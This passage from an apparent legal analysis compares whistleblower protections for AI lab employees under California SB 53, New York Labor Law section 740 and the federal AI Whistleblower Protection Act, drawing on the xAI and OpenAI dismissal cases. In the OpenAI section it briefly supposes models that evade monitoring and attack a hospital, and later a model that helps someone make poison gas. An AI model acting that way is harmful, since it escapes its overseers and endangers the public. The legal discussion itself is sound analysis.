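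She may not need to win that argument. The remedies in section 1107.1 add to those under other state laws, and California courts have long allowed claims for dismissals that violate public policy. But a court could still require an employee who reported a lawful danger to meet SB 53's difficult conditions, because the policy must come from a law and SB 53 may be the only one that fits. For such an employee, Tech Policy Press is too optimistic in arguing that the public policy claim gives AI employees significant rights without those conditions.

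| Claim or penalty | Covers a report of a lawful danger? | What the employee could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1107.1 | Yes | Injunction and legal fees; damages uncertain |
| Section 1102.5 | No | Injunction, lost pay, other damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 and legal fees |
| Dismissal against public policy | Probably, through SB 53 | Lost pay, compensation for distress and possibly punitive damages |
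| Penalty under the transparency chapter | Not a retaliation claim | Nothing |

LawAI cites a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Section 1107.1 does not contain that figure, but section 1102.5 sets a penalty of the same amount. An employee could therefore claim it if she reported a breach of law, but apparently not if she reported a danger that involved no breach.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million for breaches of the transparency chapter, and it doesn't apply to retaliation. Greenberg Traurig lists the penalty beside employees' lawsuits as a consequence of failing to comply, which could suggest otherwise. A company that misled the public about a model and then fired the person who reported it could face the penalty for the false statement, but not for the firing.

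Lost pay is likely to be the largest sum. Suppose the researcher earned $1 million a year, including equity, spent nine months out of work and then took a job paying $600,000. In the first year she would lose $750,000 while unemployed and another $100,000 in the remaining three months. The $10,000 penalty would equal about 1% of her $850,000 loss. A court might put a lower value on shares she couldn't have sold.

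SB 53 also sets no deadline for suing, as Tech Policy Press notes. California's general rules usually allow three years for a claim based on a statute and two for a claim that a dismissal violated public policy. An employee normally has only one year to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, so a careful employee would treat that as her deadline.

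### Arbitration

When they are hired, many American employees agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. SB 53 doesn't mention arbitration, so it leaves these agreements in place. California might not have been able to ban them. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court blocked a state law that stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, ruling that the law conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. Congress can make exceptions to that act, as it did for whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

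The researcher wouldn't necessarily lose her rights in arbitration. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), an arbitrator who hears this kind of claim must be able to award any remedy a court could, and the employer must pay the costs particular to arbitration. The company should therefore face the same burden of proof as in court.

Getting an early injunction could be harder. A California court can issue a temporary order while an arbitration is pending, but generally only if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise be useless. A company would argue that this stricter test replaces SB 53's reasonable cause standard. The researcher would reply that SB 53 should apply because it is the more specific statute. No court seems to have decided the question.

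Arbitration would also be bad for other employees, because arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind later courts. If the first few SB 53 cases go to arbitration, engineers may still not know years from now whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as a substantial danger.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and rose to a leadership position within months. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. He says xAI fired him because he tried to put safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story.

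Kim blames his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. He says that Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that Ba ignored those instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to company leaders about AI safety. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so its report gives only Kim's account. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shortly before he sued.

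Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply to his case, because Newsom signed it at the end of the month in which Kim lost his job, and California statutes normally govern only events after they take effect.

Kim's complaint shows why the older law is awkward for AI safety staff. He says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of law, and xAI can argue that Kim was predicting violations rather than reporting them. His claim would be stronger if he had also identified a law that xAI was already breaking.

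If the same events had happened in 2026, Kim could have relied on SB 53's protection for reports of danger. LawAI counted xAI as a frontier developer, and Kim's work on safeguards might have made him a covered employee. A complaint to Ba would have gone to someone with authority over Kim. Kim would still have needed evidence that Grok could give expert help with a weapon deadly enough to meet the act's threshold. His warnings about discrimination would not have counted as reports of catastrophic danger.

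The timing of the dismissal would have helped him show that his complaints contributed to it. The timing is weaker evidence that Ba wanted to stop the presentation, unless Ba knew what Kim planned to say.

### OpenAI's January dismissal

The first of OpenAI's disputed dismissals in 2026 came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

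SB 53 was in force by then, but it probably wouldn't help her. Sexual content can harm users, particularly children, without creating a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. She might not have been a covered employee either, since policy on what ChatGPT may say is not closely related to critical safety incidents.

Section 1102.5 would be the more promising route if she had told managers that the product would break a law, such as one protecting children. Opposing the product as unwise would not be enough. She would have to show that her warning about the law contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint alone. How the company had handled similar complaints against other executives would matter a good deal.

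### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October has come closest so far to testing SB 53. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and the law had been in force for nine months. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, which should make them covered employees on most readings of the law. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, so whether she was covered would depend more on her exact duties.

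CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI based the dismissals on a "thorough investigation" of how the three had handled sensitive information. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company says the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also praises their willingness to challenge ideas.

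The researchers reject this. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. Wang said the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't.

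Their public comments don't settle whether the firings were retaliation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes posts about AI risk that all three wrote in September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. OpenAI dismissed them about three weeks later, which looks suspicious. But many OpenAI employees had criticised the company publicly and kept their jobs, and Korbak wrote that although he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, he was very happy that he was allowed to say so. Section 1107.1 doesn't protect public posts in any case.

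OpenAI first said, according to The Straits Times, that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, the company gave Forlini a broader account of misconduct that didn't connect the firings to METR. In a retaliation case, an employee can use a changing explanation as evidence that the employer is hiding its real reason. This would not help Korbak much if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, which SB 53 doesn't protect.

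Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, although he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted fairly. Representative Greg Casar, however, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers. Both were reacting to early reports, and Nolan points out that outsiders did not yet know exactly what the researchers had shared. Some of it reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be sensitive for ordinary security reasons.

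A claim under SB 53 would have to be based on what the researchers told their own managers or officials. Suppose Korbak had warned a manager that OpenAI could not monitor its newest models well enough to stop them attacking a hospital. If he had evidence of a catastrophic danger, the law would protect that warning even though he also spoke to METR. He would need to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for his handling of information alone, and the court could examine how it had treated other employees who broke the same rules. No public evidence shows that he gave such a warning, though giving one would have been natural in his job.

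The state's case against OpenAI might help him show that his belief was reasonable. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the November lawsuit, accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But the allegations don't establish that the danger was large enough to be covered by SB 53.

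To support a request for a temporary order, the researchers could cite the effect on their former colleagues. They wrote in their letter that the dismissals and the company's statements about them have left current employees "afraid to speak" up. A judge would have to consider this effect under section 1107.1, but would also need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had retaliated for a protected report.

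None of the three appears to have sued. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce the policies it says they broke and the messages in which managers decided to fire them, unless an arbitration agreement kept the dispute private. If the usual one-year limit applies, they have until about the end of September 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner.

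## New York's general labour law and the federal bill that uses the same standard

New York has no whistleblower law written for AI companies, but its general labor law protects some warnings that SB 53 doesn't. Labor Law section 740 protects employees of any private company who report a danger that breaks no law, even if they expect it to kill far fewer than 50 people. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply a similar test to AI workers across the country.

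### The section that left the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), he wrote in a memo that AI laboratories needed to do four things, including "not fire employees that flag risks".

The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a section that would have forbidden large developers to prevent employees from telling the company or the state's Attorney General about a risk of "critical harm", or to retaliate against them for doing so. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. Employees needed reasonable cause to believe that the risk was unreasonable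 or substantial, but they would have been protected even if the company had broken no law.

The section's definition of employees included corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An employee could have asked a court for an early injunction, and the Attorney General could have sought up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person who suffered the retaliation. The bill did not require an anonymous reporting channel.

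Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) still described these protections on 12 May. Open States' *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) lists two later rounds of amendments, on 16 May and 9 June. The 9 June text has no whistleblower section, so legislators must have removed it in one of those rounds. Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June.

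The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already lacked the section. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes the removal to later amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

Bores's reason for the change was that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

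The 2026 amendments replaced most of the RAISE Act with language from SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but left out California's whistleblower chapter. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no substitute for it. The section titled "Loss of equity" only prevents a fall in share value from counting as property damage and does not concern employees' shares.

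Members of the public, presumably including employees, will be able to report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can choose not to review their reports. The RAISE Act does not protect the people who make them, but it preserves everyone's rights under other laws, which for most AI employees in New York means section 740.

### Testing Bores's reason against section 740

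Bores's explanation would have been wrong before 26 January 2022, when the state's rewrite of section 740 took effect. Before then, an employee had to show an actual violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger, according to the signing statement in Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*. An employee now needs only a reasonable belief that her employer's conduct either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

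The section sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't specify how a model must cause them, so it covers many dangers that SB 53 leaves out. An engineer could report that a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, or that it gives dangerous medical advice, without predicting a catastrophe. A danger only to property would probably not qualify, although the original RAISE Act would have covered a risk of $1 billion in damage.

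Section 740 also protects more people than SB 53, regardless of their job duties. SHRM's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Law* lists employees, former employees and independent contractors as protected. A contractor must be an individual who is not also an employer, so a freelance tester can qualify but a testing company can't.

Retaliation against a former employee includes anything that would harm her current or future employment, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. A laboratory that warned other companies not to hire a departed safety researcher because of her report could therefore violate the section. The section also protects people who object to or refuse to take part in a dangerous activity. For example, an engineer could refuse to disable a safeguard if she reasonably believed that disabling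 it would create a substantial and specific danger to the public.

The employee may report to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes courts, police, prosecutors, regulators, Congress, state legislatures and individual legislators. She could report a danger that breaks no law to a single US senator, though SB 53 might not protect her for doing so, or to the new office that will administer the RAISE Act. Journalists and independent safety organisations do not count as public bodies.

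The main drawback is that she usually has to tell her employer first. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if:

- the danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead the company to destroy evidence or conceal the problem;
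- the activity could endanger a child's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

The last exception is probably the most useful at an AI company, where managers will often have seen the same test results. An employee whose manager has read the report on a failed safeguard and approved the release anyway can go straight to the state. The exception for imminent danger may help if the release is tomorrow, but it is less suited to a small risk that continues for years.

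This requirement also makes it harder to stay anonymous. An employee who notifies the company through an unsigned report may later have to prove that she wrote it, and the company could argue that the report never reached a supervisor. SB 53 lets a covered employee avoid this problem by going directly to the Attorney General.

If the employer retaliates, the employee has two years to sue, according to JD Supra's *Employers Beware*. A court can order the company to reinstate her or give her future pay instead, and to compensate her for lost wages and benefits. It can also award legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the company acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't mention damages.

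New York's rules of proof are less favourable to employees than SB 53's. The company has a defence if it acted for reasons other than the report. SB 53 requires clear and convincing evidence of those reasons, but section 740 doesn't. Under section 740, a court can also make an employee pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

Bores was therefore mostly right about the conduct that employees could report. But the original section would have protected some people whom section 740 doesn't. It covered unpaid advisers, whereas section 740's definition of an employee, reprinted in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law*, requires "wages or other" payment. It also barred a developer's contractors from punishing their own staff for reporting the developer. Section 740 refers to the activities of "the employer", so an evaluator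 who works for a testing company and warns about a laboratory's model may have no protection even from her own boss.

The removed section also barred developers from preventing reports, a ban that could have covered secrecy agreements. Section 740 bans retaliation but has no similar rule on contracts, so a broad secrecy clause could still deter people from reporting.

### What New York still lacks

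Neither section 740 nor the RAISE Act requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to the board. Staff in New York may still be able to use a channel that their company set up for California. OpenAI's channel, for example, accepts reports from all employees.

The RAISE Act could make some of these arrangements binding. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance. The framework doesn't have to mention a reporting channel, but if a company promises one there and then ignores the reports, it may break the law, and an employee could report that violation under section 740.

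*New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (Caffera, 2021) notes that employers must post a notice of employees' rights under section 740. The notice is a general one for the whole private sector, so an AI researcher could see it without realising that section 740 covers a warning about a model.

New York also does less to keep employees' warnings secret. The RAISE Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, but a warning about a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident would have to fit one of the records law's general exceptions. The new office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will cover incidents rather than employees' warnings.

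The office can make rules and consider further "reporting or publication requirements". It could plausibly use this power to make developers publish their whistleblowing policies. A new rule against retaliation would be much harder to justify, because the act authorises rules to implement its own provisions and none of them concerns retaliation.

### Who can use New York's law

Most of the major AI developers are in California, as MultiState notes, and so are most of their staff. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so it can bind a San Francisco company whose chatbot New Yorkers use. Section 740 doesn't apply on the same basis, because it regulates how employers treat their workers.

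A researcher in a laboratory's Manhattan office has the clearest claim under section 740. One who lives and works in San Francisco probably can't rely on it merely because her company's model is available in New York. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), New York's highest court held that a man who worked in Atlanta couldn't use the state's discrimination law to challenge his dismissal because it had no impact in New York, even though the managers had made the decision in New York City. The case concerned a different statute, but a company would certainly cite it.

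California's section 1102.5 might protect the San Francisco researcher if she reports a breach of the RAISE Act. The section covers reports that an employer has violated a "state or federal statute", but it is unclear whether that includes other states' statutes. If the same conduct also breaches SB 53, as it often will, she would be safer reporting the California violation.

The RAISE Act could also help Californian employees. It requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and the new office must publish a list of the companies that do. Because the two states define a large frontier developer in almost the same words, a researcher in San Francisco who doesn't know whether SB 53 covers her employer could look for it on New York's list from 2027. The list will be less useful for identifying smaller frontier developers, which don't have to file.

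### A contractor who expects ten deaths

Suppose a freelance tester finds that an unreleased model will help a beginner make a poison gas. She thinks an attacker could use it to kill about ten people. The company plans to release the model, and doing so would break no law. She wants to warn the state's Attorney General.

If she works in Oakland, she has little protection, and the company could end her contract the next day. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, and even if she persuaded a court that she was legally an employee with safety duties, ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Section 1102.5 wouldn't help either, because she has no violation to report.

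If she works in Brooklyn, section 740 can protect her. It covers individual contractors like her, and a model that helps people make poison gas is a danger to public safety. Her test logs would help show that her belief was reasonable and that the danger was specific. Whether the danger was "substantial" could depend on how likely an attack was. The section sets no percentage, so people might dispute whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, as they might in California. Unlike in California, she wouldn't have to estimate whether an attack would kill more than 50 people.

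She should first tell the manager who supervises the tests. If he replies that the release will go ahead anyway, she can contact the Attorney General right away. If the company then ends a contract that would have paid her $15,000 a month for another four months, she could sue for the lost $60,000, a penalty of up to $10,000 and her legal fees.

Small changes in the facts could weaken her claim. If she had hired an assistant, the company could argue that she was an employer herself and so fell outside the definition. If she had gone to the Attorney General before telling the company, she would need one of the exceptions. If she had called a newspaper, neither state's whistleblower statute would protect the call.

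Illinois, which passed its own frontier AI law in 2026, also has a general whistleblower act that can cover dangerous conduct even when it is legal. Since January 2025, the act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois is therefore another exception among the states, although Sayidali and colleagues suggest that New York is the only one.

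### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, points out that it isn't limited to frontier developers or even AI laboratories. A hospital employee who discovered that a diagnostic system was missing cancers could use it.

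The federal bill covers two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal advanced AI technology. William Saunders described such a weakness when he told senators that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's models. The second concerns an "AI violation", either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

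Gantt gives the example of an employee who warns that a model makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. This harm is a danger to public health but may never reach the catastrophic threshold, so SB 53 would probably exclude the warning. Section 740 would probably cover it in New York.

Smulison writes in *The Future of AI Regulation* that an employee could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, a congressional committee or any member of Congress. The employee could also report to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media and watchdog groups would probably not qualify for protection.

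| | SB 53's protection for danger reports | New York's section 740 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees, former employees and independent contractors |
| Danger | Must result from a catastrophic risk | No minimum number of deaths | No minimum, but the employer must have failed to respond appropriately |
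| Duty to tell the employer first | No | Usually, before going to a public body | Not expressly |
| Report to one member of Congress | Unclear | Protected | Protected |
| Lost pay | Uncertain | Yes | Double |
| Existing arbitration agreements | Still apply | Still apply | Can't block a lawsuit |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers only | Not required | Not required |

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the bill's remedies. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, with an absolute limit of ten years.

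The bill's ban on forced arbitration would let an employee take a retaliation claim to court even if she had agreed to arbitration when she was hired. That would be an advance, since states may be unable to make this change. The bill would also prevent employees from signing away their rights under it, so a company couldn't use a secrecy agreement to punish a protected report.

### What its supporters would change

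Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill but propose many amendments. Their most important objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Section 740 and the law for federal employees protect reports of a substantial and specific danger without this condition. Under the federal bill, an AI employee would also have to show that the company had not responded appropriately, and the company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence.

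That fear is somewhat exaggerated, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond. A superficial response wouldn't defeat her claim if a reasonable person would have thought it inadequate. The condition causes more trouble when an employee first reports a danger. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger and is fired on the spot, the company hasn't failed to respond, because it has only just learned of the problem. She may have reported a danger but not yet an "AI violation". Deleting the condition would solve this.

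The bill also covers only violations of federal law. An employee who reported that her company had breached SB 53 or the RAISE Act would need other protection, unless the breach also involved a security weakness or a qualifying danger. Gitau and colleagues propose covering state AI laws and letting employees report to state regulators and attorneys general. Without these changes, the federal bill would do little to protect someone who reported a false safety statement to California's Attorney General.

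Like SB 53, the bill leaves out many outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This seems the right test, because that access lets an evaluator see the danger.

Another proposal would specify that back pay includes equity. The paper cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who lost a year's pay would receive about $1.1 million if a court doubled the whole amount. If the court left out the equity, she would receive about $480,000 to $620,000, which could be less than she lost.

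The supporters also want to fine companies that retaliate up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million. The bill currently makes companies pay only the employee, and even a large award might not deter a company that spends billions on staff. Directors would take a $50 million fine seriously, but 1% of revenue seems excessive for a minor act of retaliation, and a court or agency would need clear rules for setting lower fines.

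Some proposals would bring the federal bill closer to state law. California lets an employee seek an injunction to get her job back before trial, which the federal bill doesn't provide for. New York protects people who refuse to take part in dangerous or illegal activities, but the federal bill doesn't expressly protect them. Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company disproves it.

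Many researchers at AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job can force them to leave the country. The supporters would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew a visa petition because of a report, and would let the employee stay and work while her complaint was pending. Section 740 already treats a threat to report a worker to immigration authorities as retaliation, but only the federal government can extend a visa.

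Finally, the supporters would protect employees who go public after official channels have failed, when they reasonably believe those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, and it would probably be the hardest amendment to pass. Bullock and Arnold consider it sensible that the current bill limits reports of danger to officials and people inside the company, because a broader rule might let disgruntled employees pass trade secrets to competitors.

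### The bill's prospects and the risk to state law

In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Industry had hardly opposed it, and it required companies only to refrain from retaliating. Eighteen months later, it had not become law, and Smulison describes both versions as pending.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and Grassley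 and his colleagues would have to introduce theirs again.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not meant to override state protections, and its supporters describe it as a federal floor that states can exceed. The greater risk is that Congress will pass it as part of a deal that overrides state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to do that, according to Cooley. Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, had also led a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August 2026, so its effect on state law will depend on the text lawmakers adopt.

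Whistleblower groups oppose such a trade. Their joint letter to congressional leaders, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), argues that overriding state AI laws would leave employees with a right to report violations of rules that no longer exist. Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo signed both this letter and the right-to-warn letter.

The groups are right that a federal law overriding state rules on AI developers could remove SB 53's transparency duties and its special protection for reports of danger. But they go too far in predicting that employees everywhere would lose protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law. New York's Section 740 covers employers in general, so a federal ban on state AI regulation would probably leave it in place unless Congress worded the ban very broadly. An engineer in Manhattan could then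 still be protected when warning the state about a dangerous model, while an engineer in San Francisco who gave the same warning to California's Attorney General might not be.
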